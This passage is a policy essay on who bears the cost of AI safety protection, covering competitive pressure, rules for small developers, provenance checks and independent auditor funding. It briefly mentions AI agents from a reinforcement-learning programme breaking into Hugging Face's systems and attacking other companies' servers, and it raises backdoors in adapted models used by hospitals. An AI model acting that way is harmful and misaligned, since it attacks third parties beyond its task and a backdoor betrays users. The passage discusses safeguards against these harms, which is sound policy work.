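The developer initially pays for protection and passes on what it can of the cost to its customers. Much of the benefit goes to other people, such as a patient whose pharmacist gets honest advice, or a company whose servers an agent would otherwise have attacked. When protection is missing, some of them are harmed. Hugging Face, for example, had to deal with a break-in by agents from a training programme it had no part in. Sean Heelan, quoted by thezvi, thinks a company should go ahead with reinforcement learning only if it can guarantee that the training won't interfere with anyone else, however difficult that is.

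A company that pays for protection can lose customers to one that doesn't, because customers can't see the difference. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. The argument is correct, though it is also convenient for a company that has just had a series of accidents. A rule that applies to every large developer removes most of the advantage of skipping protection.

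Small developers would find the same rules harder to afford, because a secure log or an outside audit costs a fair amount even for a small model. Lehane wants safety requirements to apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable models. That limit is reasonable for the risk of an agent attacking other companies, but less so for integrity, because a hospital may well use a small, cheap model that somebody has adapted, and a backdoor in it could do real harm. Hashes, signed checkpoints and records of data sources are cheap enough to expect from almost anyone who sells a model for such uses. The hospital could require them in its contract.

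The checkers also need an income that doesn't depend on pleasing the company. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money". Anthropic is discussing pilots with non-profit groups that would use their own funds, which keeps the pilots independent but limits their size. Alternatively, large developers could pay a levy, and a public body could choose the auditor for each one. No company could then reward a lenient auditor with another contract.
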